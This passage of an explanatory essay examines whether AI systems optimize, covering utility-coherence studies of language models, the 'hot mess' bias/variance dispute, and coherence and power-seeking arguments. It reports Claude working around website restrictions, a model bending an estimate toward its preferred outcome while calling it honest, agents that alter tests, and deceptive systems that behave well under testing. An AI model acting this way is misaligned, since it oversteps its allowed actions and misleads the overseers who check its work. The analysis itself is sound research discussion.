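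Reinforcement learning on outcomes rewards a result without specifying how to reach it. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to check its work through this kind of training, and the Sokoban network learned to plan although nobody trained it on plans. Bush and colleagues examined versions of the Sokoban network saved during training and found that it began to benefit from extra thinking time at about the same point as it began to represent its plans clearly.

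Rewarding results can also teach a habit that usually works. Suppose an agent trains on 100 tasks and runs into an obstacle, such as a broken tool, in 20 of them. If it always gives up, it completes 80 tasks. If it tries another way and succeeds half the time, it completes 90, so training will favour trying another way. But if none of the obstacles in training are prohibitions, training doesn't teach the agent to distinguish a broken tool from one it isn't allowed to use.

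This may help explain some recent incidents. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In most cases, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Claude may have been trying to complete its task and treated the restriction as a problem to solve. Or it may have learned to keep trying whenever something blocks it, whether or not that serves any goal.

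Researchers could tell these apart by making the workaround pointless. Suppose a website blocks an agent from downloading a table, and the agent finds the same table in a file it already has. An agent whose only goal is to finish the task should use the file. An agent with a habit of persistence may keep trying to get past the block, much as GPT-OSS-20B kept fetching keys after researchers had removed the door. Researchers could also tell the agent that reporting the restriction counts as completing the task.

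Anthropic's finding fits both explanations, and both could be partly true. Getting around an unfamiliar restriction usually takes some idea of which steps would work, so a simple reflex is unlikely to fully explain the finding. But an agent can be good at finding the next step without a goal that would last beyond the task.

| Process | Does it compare candidates? | Does it represent the standard inside? | Does the output follow when the standard changes? | Is the standard about the world or about accuracy? |
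|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | Yes, and it keeps the best | Yes, as the evaluation | Yes | The world, if the program is playing and not just analysing |
| Leela's network without search | Probably, in some positions | Partly: it predicts who will win but doesn't always choose accordingly | Only after retraining or direct changes to its activity | The world |
| Sokoban network | Yes: conflicting paths compete | Partly: it represents the targets | It can follow changes to the level, but a new goal would probably need retraining | The world |
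| Choosing a rhyme | It has more than one candidate, but may not score them | Probably, as the sound to match | Yes, if the first line changes | The text it is writing |
| Written reasoning about what to do | Often | Yes, if the text states it | Usually, if the reasoning determines the choice | The world |

### A whole can optimize when its parts don't

The move generator in the two-move chess program applies the rules of chess to list legal moves, without ranking them. The evaluation adds and subtracts the values of pieces. A comparison function takes two numbers, such as 0 and −8, and returns the larger. None of these parts searches for a good move, but the program does, because a loop passes each move from one part to the next and keeps the best.

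If the programmer reverses the sign of the evaluation, the program will favor moves that lose material, though the move generator and the loop work as before. If the programmer instead removes the comparison and makes it play the first legal move on the list, the program no longer optimizes, although most of its code is unchanged.

So a system can optimize even if it is built from recall, deduction and belief updating, none of which involves optimization. An agent might recall three possible suppliers, deduce which of them can deliver on time, estimate the probability that each will be late, and then choose the one with the lowest expected cost. The first three steps could work just as they would in a system that only answers questions. The last step, together with whatever feeds options into it, makes the agent an optimizer. The Sokoban network is a learned example, since its filters only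 multiply and add but together find routes.

The comparison can also happen outside the neural network. A chatbot that writes 16 replies and sends only the best is an optimizer as a whole, even if its language model only continues text. Examining the language model alone wouldn't reveal this, so we have to ask the four questions about the whole system as well as each part.

A system that optimizes can have parts that don't, and assuming that every part does is the opposite mistake. A chess program's evaluation function, for example, doesn't try to win. It gives a low score to a position in which the program is about to lose, and the program would play worse if the function gave every position a high score.

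### Deciding how to decide

A system also can't optimize all of its own thinking. A chess program could spend a second working out whether ten more seconds of search would be worthwhile. It could first work out whether to use that second, and so on, but if every calculation required an earlier one to justify it, the program would never move. The same problem arises for inference, as Lewis Carroll's Tortoise showed, but here each extra level also takes computing time.

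Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, works through the example of a firm that pays programmers to calculate its best level of production. Let $e$ be the wage rate, $r$ a rule that gives a production level for each wage, $U$ the profit before the cost of calculation, and $C$ that cost. A firm that takes the cost into account should choose the rule that maximizes

$$U(e, r(e)) - C(e, r)$$

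Suppose the best output is 500 units when wages are low and 300 when they are high. A rule that covers both cases costs more to work out than "always produce 500". When wages are low, both rules give 500, so the simpler one is better once the firm subtracts the cost of working out the rule. But to pick the right simple rule for each wage, the firm needs a higher-level rule that covers both cases, which has its own cost. The same argument applies to that rule and to every level above it. Mongin shows that if rules with more distinct outcomes always cost more, the process never settles unless the best output is the same at every wage.

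Mongin doesn't think that every regress is a problem. In some, further reflection beyond a certain level leads to the same decision. The firm could also optimize at a few levels and then follow a fixed rule, but in that case it has stopped optimizing. Mongin presents this as an argument against equating optimization with rationality, not as a proof that optimizing is impossible.

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, reaches a more favourable result. Suppose someone can take $100 or gamble on a 500-digit number, winning $200 if it isn't prime and nothing if it is. They could also test the number, or first read a book about how to test it, but each option adds uncertainty about whether it is worth the effort. Lipman proves that if a theorist keeps adding every way of resolving the uncertainty, the list of options eventually stops growing, though the process may have to continue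 past infinitely many rounds. The theorist can then describe the person as choosing what seems best to them from the complete list.

This doesn't remove the limit on what a system can do because, as Lipman points out, the theorist goes through the infinite sequence, while the person just chooses. Lin (2014) observes that people stop at some finite level in daily life, and asks what makes it rational to stop there.

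Leela's programmers wrote the rule for choosing which position the search visits next, and the engine follows that rule without comparing it with others. A language model can write several paragraphs about whether a problem deserves more thought, but it produces each word of them with a forward pass that it didn't first decide to run.

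## Whether language models' choices and errors fit one objective

A chess engine doesn't choose each step of its computation, yet as a whole it pursues a single objective. Researchers have also studied the behavior of whole language models to find out whether the same is true of them. Some researchers ask models to choose between outcomes and check whether one ranking explains all the choices. Others look at models' mistakes, because a system that competently pursues the wrong goal should tend to go wrong in the same way each time.

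### Fitting utilities to choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and told the models to reply only with the letter of the one they preferred. The researchers asked about the same pair repeatedly and in both orders, because a model's answers vary and can depend on which option comes first.

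They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ depends on the gap between their means, relative to their combined spread:

$$z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}, \qquad \Pr(\text{choose } x) = \Phi(z)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. Suppose two outcomes have means of 1.0 and 0.4, and each has a variance of 0.18. The top and bottom of the fraction are both 0.6, so the language model should choose the better outcome $\Phi(1)$, or 84%, of the time. If a third outcome has a mean of −0.2 and the same variance, the fit predicts that the language model will choose the best outcome over it 98% of the time, even if the model was never asked to compare those two.

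These predictions can fail, unlike a utility function that an analyst writes to match behaviour already observed. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and the fit has to account for all of them with 1,000 numbers.

The fit was better for models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The largest models had cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, in fewer than 1% of triples of options. Choosing by coin flip would produce cycles in 25%. More capable models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

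Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge as models grow, and that models increasingly use them to make decisions. The evidence for a consistent ranking of outcomes is strong, but most of it comes from one kind of question. Their probes could predict an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity, which suggests that the model represents something like the ranking. But a model could represent a ranking and use it only when someone asks for one.

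### Making an outcome better or worse

A ranking of fixed outcomes may not extend to new ones. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) varied outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list in small steps from worse to better, producing 100 "ladders" of seven versions each. A ladder about a recession might run from a very deep one to a very mild one. Models chose between each version and each of the same 30 other outcomes, 20 times per pair. A model should choose a milder recession over any given alternative at least as often as it chooses a deeper one. If it chooses the fourth version in 10 of 20 trials and the milder fifth version in only 9, it fails the test for that ladder and that alternative.

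With reasoning turned on, GPT-5.4-mini passed 74.3% of these tests, while the larger GPT-5.4 passed 58.6% and the smallest model in the family, GPT-5.4-nano, passed 58.2%. With reasoning off, mini passed 54.1%, GPT-5.4 41.3% and nano 25.3%. Reasoning helped all three models, but the larger ones weren't reliably more coherent. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score of any model, 80.1%.

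When GPT-5.4 chose between two versions from the same ladder, it picked the better one 99.4% of the time, so confusion about which version was better doesn't explain its failure. It was inconsistent only when it compared those versions with something else.

The test is strict, since a single dip in six steps fails it. If the steps were independent, a score of 58.6% would mean that about 91% of steps rose or stayed level, and 74.3% would mean that about 95% did. The test is also lenient in one way, because a model that ignores the ladder and rejects all seven versions every time still passes. Opus 4.6's choices changed little from step to step and showed a statistically significant upward trend in only 58% of the tests, so its high score may partly reflect this leniency.

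The two studies also compare scale differently. Mazeika and colleagues compared models from many developers, whereas the GPT-5.4 comparison covers three sizes of one model. Ajayi and colleagues caution that the effect of size is hard to isolate because developers often train small models to imitate larger ones.

### Changing the list of options

Preferences can also shift when the outcomes stay the same but the list changes. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios with different returns and risks. Where they could access a model's scores for possible next tokens, they treated those scores as utilities. If "A" scores 2 and "B" scores 1, softmax makes the model pick A 73% of the time. This description fits any result for a single question, because some set of scores fits any set of probabilities.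 It becomes testable once the same portfolios appear in several questions.

The models' rankings were almost perfectly transitive, and the models avoided portfolios with both a lower return and a higher risk. But changing a portfolio's place on the list could change its score, and adding a clearly worse third portfolio could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two to the other. The order of preference mostly stayed the same, so these changes matter mainly when two options are nearly equal.

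### Preferences as incentives

A system that maximized utility over states of the world should work harder when a better outcome depends on its work. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven models. They first used each model's forced choices to fit utilities, which predicted held-out choices 94.4% of the time. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and translate from Chinese. The prompt said that if the work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving a number of people or animals. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in another.

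A panel of other language models then compared the finished pieces without knowing which outcome was at stake. Leaving out ties, they preferred the work done for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. A larger gap in utility didn't raise that rate, and neither did letting the models reason before they wrote the essays.

The models had room to improve, since judges preferred their work 76.8% of the time when Zhou and Ackerman added a plea to do well. The effect was clear in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. Work for a sponsor with a harmful cause won only 40.5% of the time against work with no cause attached. But Zhou and Ackerman had picked causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so this result doesn't show that the fitted utilities had an effect.

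These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that one utility function governs everything the models do, but they don't show that the models' preferences are meaningless. A human translator may care which charity receives a donation and still translate equally well for either. The models may also have treated the sponsor as fictional. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the latest frontier models, and they note that preferences could guide behaviour in settings they didn't try.

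### Preferences that change an answer

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found some of those settings in *Value Leakage*. In one test, a user asks for an accurate estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes, and says that an estimate above a certain threshold will lead to a donation to a good cause, and one below it to a bad cause. A matching prompt reverses the rule. The number of spots is the same under both rules, but most models' estimates shifted toward the side that produced the good donation.

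In one case, the good donation required an estimate below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and kept revising its assumptions, reaching 48 million, 41 million and finally 36 million. In its summarized reasoning, it repeatedly called the estimate honest. This resembles a search that stops at the first acceptable answer, where what counts as acceptable depends partly on the model's preference.

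In another test, the researchers asked models which leisure activities they preferred, then in a separate conversation asked them to pick randomly between two activities for a user. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models more often picked the activities they had said they preferred. In an exploratory experiment, models also put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. Zhou and Ackerman looked for this kind of effect and didn't find it.

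One possible explanation for the difference is that writing a better essay takes extra work, while changing a number or picking a different activity doesn't. That wouldn't explain the money transfers. Betley and colleagues don't assume that a model pursues the same values in every context, and they infer some of the values from the behaviour they want to explain.

The giraffe test also complicates the distinction between aiming at accuracy and aiming at a state of the world. The waiter with three dishes had a goal that raised a question but didn't affect its answer. In the giraffe test, a preference about donations changes the answer, even though the user asked only for an accurate estimate.

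Other studies find that models' preferences don't fully carry over from one task to another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated how much weight models give to a partner's payoff and to the environment. Both weights were lower when inferred from strategic games than from standard one-off questions.

In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge how much a person would pay for various items. If someone would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, they should be indifferent between the first item and the second plus $10. The models' answers were too inconsistent in this way for any single utility function to summarize them faithfully. But the models were predicting someone else's preferences, so the results provide little evidence about whether they have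 consistent preferences of their own.

Future models may be more consistent. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) expect this partly because developers increasingly train models to answer consistently and keep a stable character. If they are right, a better fit to one utility function would partly reflect deliberate training, not just scale.

### Splitting errors into bias and variance

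Suppose an AI agent deletes a file it should have kept. If it deletes the same file in all 30 attempts, it may be pursuing a goal that its developers didn't intend. If it makes a different mistake each time, that explanation is less likely.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this idea into a measurement. They ran each model many times on the same question and split its average error into two parts:

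$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely its answers scatter around their average. The paper defines "error-incoherence" as the share of the error that comes from variance:

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}$$

Suppose the right answer is 10. An older model's answers average 10.3 and have a variance of 0.01. Its squared bias is 0.09 and its total error is 0.10, so its error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, is 10%. A newer model's answers average 10.01 and have a variance of 0.001. Its squared bias is 0.0001 and its total error is 0.0011, so its error-incoherence is 91%. The newer model's error-incoherence is about nine times higher, even though its answers vary less and its total error is about 90 times smaller.

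The study covered Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models, all available in the summer of 2025. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixing real software, and answering questions about safety-relevant attitudes, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. For the multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues used a version of the split based on log probabilities.

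### Longer reasoning and larger models

The most consistent finding was that errors were more incoherent on questions where models reasoned longer or took more actions. Hard questions might simply lead to more random mistakes, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. Errors were more incoherent in attempts with longer reasoning, even though these were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

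But when the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Perhaps models reason longer when they are uncertain how to proceed, and that uncertainty, rather than the longer reasoning, makes their answers vary.

Averaging several answers also reduces scatter. If the older model in the example averaged 10 independent answers, its variance would fall from 0.01 to 0.001 and its error-incoherence from 10% to about 1%. Its bias would stay the same. An agent that acts in the world often can't use this method, because it can't undo an action and try again.

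Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors, and on easy questions their errors were also less incoherent. On the hardest questions, error incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers to imitate an optimizer that moved step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. The networks were trained to predict each step from the current position, with numbers written as digits, and then had to continue from their own predictions. Larger networks did better, and bias fell much faster with size than variance did. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

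This is limited evidence about how AI systems acquire goals. All the training examples led toward the minimum of one function, so the networks had no competing objective to learn. A network could also predict the steps without calculating the function or comparing positions, so even perfect imitation wouldn't show that it was searching for the minimum.

### The dispute over the "hot mess"

Hägele and colleagues take their results as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the experiments can't support conclusions about superintelligent systems. Under the paper's measure, a system with a tiny variance and an even tinier bias would count as highly incoherent, even though it could be extremely good at achieving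 things. A broken model that always gives the same answer would count as coherent.

One of the paper's authors replied that a low bias would still be reassuring, because any unintended goals would differ between runs. That would make it harder for many copies of a system to work together toward such a goal, but a single run could still do serious harm.

Bias is also an unreliable sign of a wrong goal. A model that always names Sydney as the capital of Australia has no variance, but its error comes from having a fact wrong. The post makes a similar point about the smaller imitation networks, which missed the minimum because they couldn't follow the path. Variation can also serve a single goal, as in rock-paper-scissors, where the safest strategy is to choose at random with each move equally likely.

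A harder objection in the post is that the paper assumes systems don't deceive their developers. The author replied that a deceptive system would show up as biased because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody intended. But if the system behaved well whenever researchers tested it, they would measure only its unintentional mistakes.

The two sides also interpret the results on scale differently. According to the post, in most experiments error-incoherence stayed level or fell as models got larger, and Google's Gemma 3 models became less incoherent on four of five groups of questions. The author pointed to the imitation networks and to a survey in which people judged more intelligent animals, organizations and AI models to be less coherent. Neither measures how language models behave, so the evidence from language models themselves remains mixed. The revised abstract says the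 effect of scale depends on the experiment.

The paper also makes a theoretical argument that systems that optimize a fixed objective have "measure zero" among all dynamical systems, which roughly means that a system picked at random would almost never be one. The post responds by quoting Claude Opus 4.5, which points out that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English. The author agreed, and said the point was that developers have to work hard to get any such property. This leaves open whether training will make a system a reliable optimizer before it gives the system the right objective.

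In the discussion under the post, one author conceded that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they had measured. Hägele and colleagues also revised their blog post, and now describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. They still warn about systems that coherently pursue a badly chosen training objective. If developers reward an agent for passing tests, for example, it may learn to alter the tests every time.

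### What "coherent" means

Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for several kinds of consistency:

| What has to be consistent | Who tested it | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Choices between fixed outcomes | Mazeika and colleagues | Preferring A to B, B to C and C to A |
| Choices when an outcome or the list changes | Ajayi and colleagues; Buchanan and Foster | Choosing a mild recession less often than a deep one against the same alternative |
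| Stated preferences and other behaviour | Zhou and Ackerman; Betley and colleagues | Ranking an outcome highly but working no harder for it |
| Errors across separate attempts | Hägele and colleagues | Making a different mistake each time |
| Effort within one attempt | None of these studies directly | Abandoning a task halfway through for no reason |

A system can be coherent in one of these ways and not in others. An agent might pick a project at random at the start of each run and then work on it skilfully for a week. Its runs would have little in common, but within each run it could be described as pursuing a single objective. For a developer worried about what one running copy might do, consistency within a run matters more than consistency between runs.

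A commenter on the post uses "coherence" in another sense, to mean how well a system's parts work together. Google is probably less coherent in this sense now than when it had fewer than 10 employees, although it can do far more. In coherence arguments, which are about expected utility, the word instead describes choices that don't add up to an avoidable loss.

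## The argument that advanced AI will maximize expected utility

Coherence arguments start from the idea that an agent whose choices conflict with each other will lose things it wants. In the talk that gave the example of a chess-playing robot, Omohundro also argued that any agent must act as if it maximizes expected utility, or else others can exploit it. Exploitation here means losing resources without getting anything worthwhile in return, by the agent's own standards. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, makes a similar case with many worked examples. Together with Omohundro's account of what maximizers do, this gives an argument about risk:

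1. Others can exploit any agent that doesn't act as if it maximizes expected utility.
2. Advanced AI systems will avoid exploitation.
3. So advanced AI systems will act as if they maximize expected utility.
4. Systems that maximize expected utility seek power and resources.
5. So advanced AI systems will seek power and resources.

### A money pump

Suppose an agent prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and will pay a dollar for each move to a city it prefers. It starts in San Francisco with $30. It pays a dollar to go to Berkeley, another to go to San Jose, and a third to return to San Francisco, where it has three dollars less than when it started. After ten rounds it has no money left. Philosophers call this a money pump. The example with these cities is Omohundro's, and Yudkowsky repeats it.

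No utility function fits these preferences, because each city would need a higher number than the one before it, all the way around the circle. The argument doesn't determine which city the agent should like best, since any of the six ways to rank three cities without ties would stop the loss.

Yudkowsky also shows that someone who only wants to save lives can end up choosing as if each life had a price. In his example, Robert, a hospital administrator, wants to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. A liver transplant costs $1,000,000 and saves one life, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. If Robert pays for the transplant and turns down the machine, swapping them would save two more lives and leave $900,000 to spend. Once no such swap remains, an observer can describe Robert's choices with a single price per life, even if Robert has never thought of that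 price or would be horrified by it. This description requires each option to be small compared with the budget.

### The four axioms

Consistent rankings are only part of expected utility theory, which also covers choices between lotteries, meaning sets of outcomes with probabilities attached. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern identified four conditions, or axioms, that preferences between lotteries must meet:

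- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if $X$ is at least as good as $Y$, and $Y$ is at least as good as $Z$, then $X$ is at least as good as $Z$.
- Independence: if the agent prefers $X$ to $Y$, it also prefers a chance $p$ of $X$ (and otherwise $Z$) to the same chance of $Y$ (and otherwise $Z$).
- Continuity: if the agent prefers $X$ to $Y$ and $Y$ to $Z$, then some gamble between $X$ and $Z$ is better than $Y$, and some other gamble between them is worse.

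They proved that an agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

Many people violate the independence axiom. They choose $3,000 for certain over an 80% chance of $4,000, but choose a 20% chance of $4,000 over a 25% chance of $3,000. The second choice is the same as the first with both chances of winning divided by four, so an expected utility maximizer would choose the same prize both times. This is a version of the Allais paradox.

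### What the theorems leave out

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem identifies which preferences a utility function can represent. It doesn't show that an agent with other preferences will suffer losses. Critics have pointed out that the other theorems people cite don't show this either. Dutch book theorems identify agents who will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money, but these agents lose because of their probabilities, not their preferences. The complete class theorem is about policies for acting on observations. It shows that a policy maximizes expected utility for some set of probabilities if no other policy does at least as well in every circumstance and better in some. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

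The claim that non-maximizers are exploitable therefore needs a money pump for each axiom. For circular preferences, this is easy to prove as a small theorem. If an agent will pay for every trade around a circle, a seller can collect on each one, so an agent that nobody can pump has no circular preferences. Defenders of coherence arguments point to results like this, and add that any plain-English summary of a theorem leaves out some of its assumptions. They can fairly call such results theorems, but having no circular preferences is a much weaker property than maximizing expected utility.

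There is no such money pump for continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some terrible outcome, and another penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk of it. This may be strange, but it isn't a guaranteed loss, because each penny makes the agent a little safer.

### An agent with gaps in its preferences

Completeness is a bigger problem for the argument. Suppose someone has to choose between a job in Lisbon and a job in Oslo, and prefers neither. If they are indifferent, an extra dollar of pay in Lisbon will make them prefer Lisbon. But if the jobs are attractive in very different ways, they may still prefer neither after the extra dollar. They then have a preferential gap, which completeness rules out. We can't detect the gap by watching them choose once, since they have to pick one of the jobs either way.

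An agent with a gap looks easy to exploit. Suppose it has the Lisbon job with the extra dollar. It swaps this for the Oslo job, which it doesn't consider worse, and then swaps the Oslo job for the Lisbon job without the extra dollar, which it doesn't consider worse than Oslo. It ends up with the same job it started with and one dollar less.

But its preferences don't force it to make both swaps. It can avoid the loss by never choosing an option strictly worse than one it turned down earlier. After turning down Lisbon with the extra dollar, it will refuse Lisbon without the dollar and stay in Oslo.

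The rule never makes the agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive and it knows which offers are coming. Suppose it can either take $A$ or move on to a choice between $B$ and $C$, and it considers $B$ worse than $A$. If it moves on, the rule requires it to take $C$. That would go against its preferences only if $C$ were worse than $B$. But then $C$ would also be worse than $A$, and an agent that knew the offers in advance would have taken $A$.

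Real agents rarely know which offers are coming, and an agent that gives up one option may find that both remaining options are worse. But an agent with complete preferences could make the same mistake, so we can blame the loss on ignorance instead of incomplete preferences. Some defenders of the argument reply that agents still tend to become more efficient in practice as their preferences become more complete. This is plausible, but it's a prediction about training and experience that no theorem guarantees.

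The rule also makes the agent's choices depend on its history. It refuses the lower-paid Lisbon job if it once turned down the better-paid one, but otherwise it might accept. A utility function over jobs can't produce both answers. An analyst can account for them with a utility function over whole histories, but can find one of those for any behaviour.

### How much effort exploitation is worth avoiding

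Developers will work hard to make advanced AI systems competent, and a system that anyone can drain of money isn't very competent. This is a reasonable case for expecting AI to avoid exploitation, but some competitive institutions do well despite having circular preferences. Suppose three directors on a company's board vote on plans X, Y and Z. From best to worst, Alice ranks them Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. By two votes to one, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Companies still use majority votes, presumably because it is hard to exploit these circular preferences or because voting has other benefits.

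A money pump harms an agent only if someone knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and controls what the agent wants to buy. An agent with consistent preferences can still believe a lie, or lose money to a trader who understands the market better. An agent with inconsistent preferences might therefore gain more from learning about markets than from making its preferences consistent.

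Perfect consistency also requires a lot of computation. If outcomes differ in 50 yes-or-no features, an agent has about 1.1 quadrillion outcomes to rank. Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation, but adds that a system much more intelligent than people may still look coherent to them because they can't spot its remaining inconsistencies.

An AI designing its successor might not want to remove a cycle from its preferences. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If it makes its successor prefer A to C instead, the successor will spend resources to get A when C is available, which the original AI considers a waste.

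A weaker claim is easier to defend. AI systems will probably be nearly consistent in situations they often meet, especially where people could profit from their mistakes. But we can infer little from this about what they would do in a rare situation, such as an opportunity to take control of a government.

### From consistent choices to goals

Even if advanced AI systems act as if they maximize expected utility, it only follows that some utility function fits their choices, which is true of any choices. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Shah concludes that coherence arguments can't show that an intelligent system has goals. A system could predict the effects of all its actions very accurately and never use those predictions to decide what to do. Shah also points out that Omohundro's paper on AI drives defines artificial intelligence as a system with goals that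 it tries to accomplish by acting, so the paper assumes the property that critics want it to establish.

An AI that could foresee the exact results of each of its actions would not need probabilities. The independence and continuity axioms would then hardly matter, and the theory would require little more than a consistent ranking of outcomes. Someone who worries about powerful AI has at least as much reason to worry about this system as about one that has to guess. The danger must therefore come from what the system prefers, which the axioms don't specify.

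One defence accepts this and claims only that if a system has goals, expected utility is the right way to model it. Its supporters also expect people to want such systems, because protecting the world from dangerous AI would take long-term plans in the physical world. That may be a good reason to expect AI systems with goals, but it depends on what people choose to build.

Another defence is that if treating a system as a maximizer is the best way to predict it, the system will seem goal-directed and will probably seek whatever helps it reach its goal. A twitching robot doesn't meet this condition. Shah responds that many people predict their laptops best by imagining that the laptops want things, which shows only how little those people know about laptops. The defence is more convincing when the predictions are accurate in new situations, including for someone who knows how the system works.

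Defenders also argue that if an agent is graded on later outcomes during training, strategies that waste resources by going in circles will score worse, so the agent should end up with something like a ranking of outcomes. This is probably the best of the three defences, but it relies on how developers train AI, not on the threat of money pumps. *Foom and Doom 2* traces Yudkowsky's expectation that a superintelligence will behave like a utility maximizer to a similar assumption, that a superintelligence will care only about outcomes. A commenter doubts that Yudkowsky holds such a strict view.

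### Coherence as a pressure

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies to Shah that coherence can make some behaviour more likely without ruling any out. Suppose two parked cars each have a couple inside. One couple is enjoying the conversation, while the other is arguing about whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second will probably drive off when the argument is over. Similarly, an AI system's behaviour may fit some utility function while its actual preferences conflict, and if it resolves the conflict, its behaviour will change.

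In another of Grace's examples, an assistant agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then switches to an evening-only membership for $6. The user now pays $1 more than the original price for a worse membership. An observer could say that the assistant likes this sequence of purchases for its own sake. But if it wants its user to have a good membership and more money, both the assistant and its developers have a reason to change how it decides. Competition may also favour assistants that waste less.

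Grace expects these changes to leave systems pursuing roughly the same goals as before, but more effectively. For example, an agent that will trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on trading twelve than to acquire an unrelated goal, such as riding a dolphin. Removing inconsistencies should therefore make systems more goal-directed on average.

This conclusion is more modest than the original argument's, and Grace doesn't know how strong the pressure is. Evolution and culture have had hundreds of thousands of years to make humans consistent, and people still choose inconsistently in the Allais paradox. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also limits the claim to systems that are already somewhat goal-directed.

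An agent with circular preferences may not want to change them. The traveller between the three cities loses three dollars a round, but thought each move was worth a dollar when making it. It would consider the round a mistake only if it cared more about the total cost than about the three improvements it paid for.

### Whether maximizers seek power

In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) argues that most goals require physical and computing resources, so a system that maximizes expected utility will usually want more of them. Suppose a system's utility is 1 if a particular house is still standing next year and 0 if it isn't. The house has a 0.99 chance of still standing, and taking over the local fire service would raise this to 0.999. If the takeover has no downside, a maximizer will choose it, even though its goal concerns only one house. In *Formalizing Convergent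 Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares found such arguments intuitively compelling but mostly philosophical, and developed formal models to support them.

But suppose the utility function also subtracts 0.1 if the system takes control of something that isn't its own. The takeover then scores 0.899, so the system leaves the fire service alone while still maximizing expected utility. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) gives the example of a trading program that copies a profit-maximizing trader when the trader's choice is legal, and otherwise doesn't trade. The post also notes that chess engines are far better than any human, yet consider only legal moves and never try to hack their way out of the game.

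These examples show that maximizers needn't seek power, but they don't show that it is easy to build ones that don't. A capable system might influence the fire service in a way the penalty doesn't cover. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines the leading defences of the claim that agents with very different goals will all seek power. Thorstad concludes that none of them establishes a version of the claim strong enough to support the argument that AI will disempower humanity.

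The post about the trading program suggests that the real disagreement is about which systems are easier to train, more competitive and more likely to emerge once AI does AI research. Training an AI to respect limits on its actions can be harder than training it to get results. For example, a trading firm knows its profit every day but may wait years for a court to decide whether a trade was legal. A developer could train a profit-maximizing system first, then train a second system to imitate the first except where the first breaks the rules. The post estimates very roughly that this would double the cost of training. This approach wouldn't help if the first system was too dangerous to train.

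### Processes that make no choices

A money pump works only on an agent that will give up one thing for another. It wouldn't work on the program that deduced the bus takes the long route, because that program wouldn't pay to replace its conclusion with a different one. The same is true of a Hopfield network settling into a stored memory.

Dutch books may seem to be an exception, since they concern beliefs. Yudkowsky imagines someone who gives a coin a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. By those probabilities, a fair price is 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads and 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on tails. Together the tickets cost $1.30 and always pay $1, so someone who buys both loses 30 cents.

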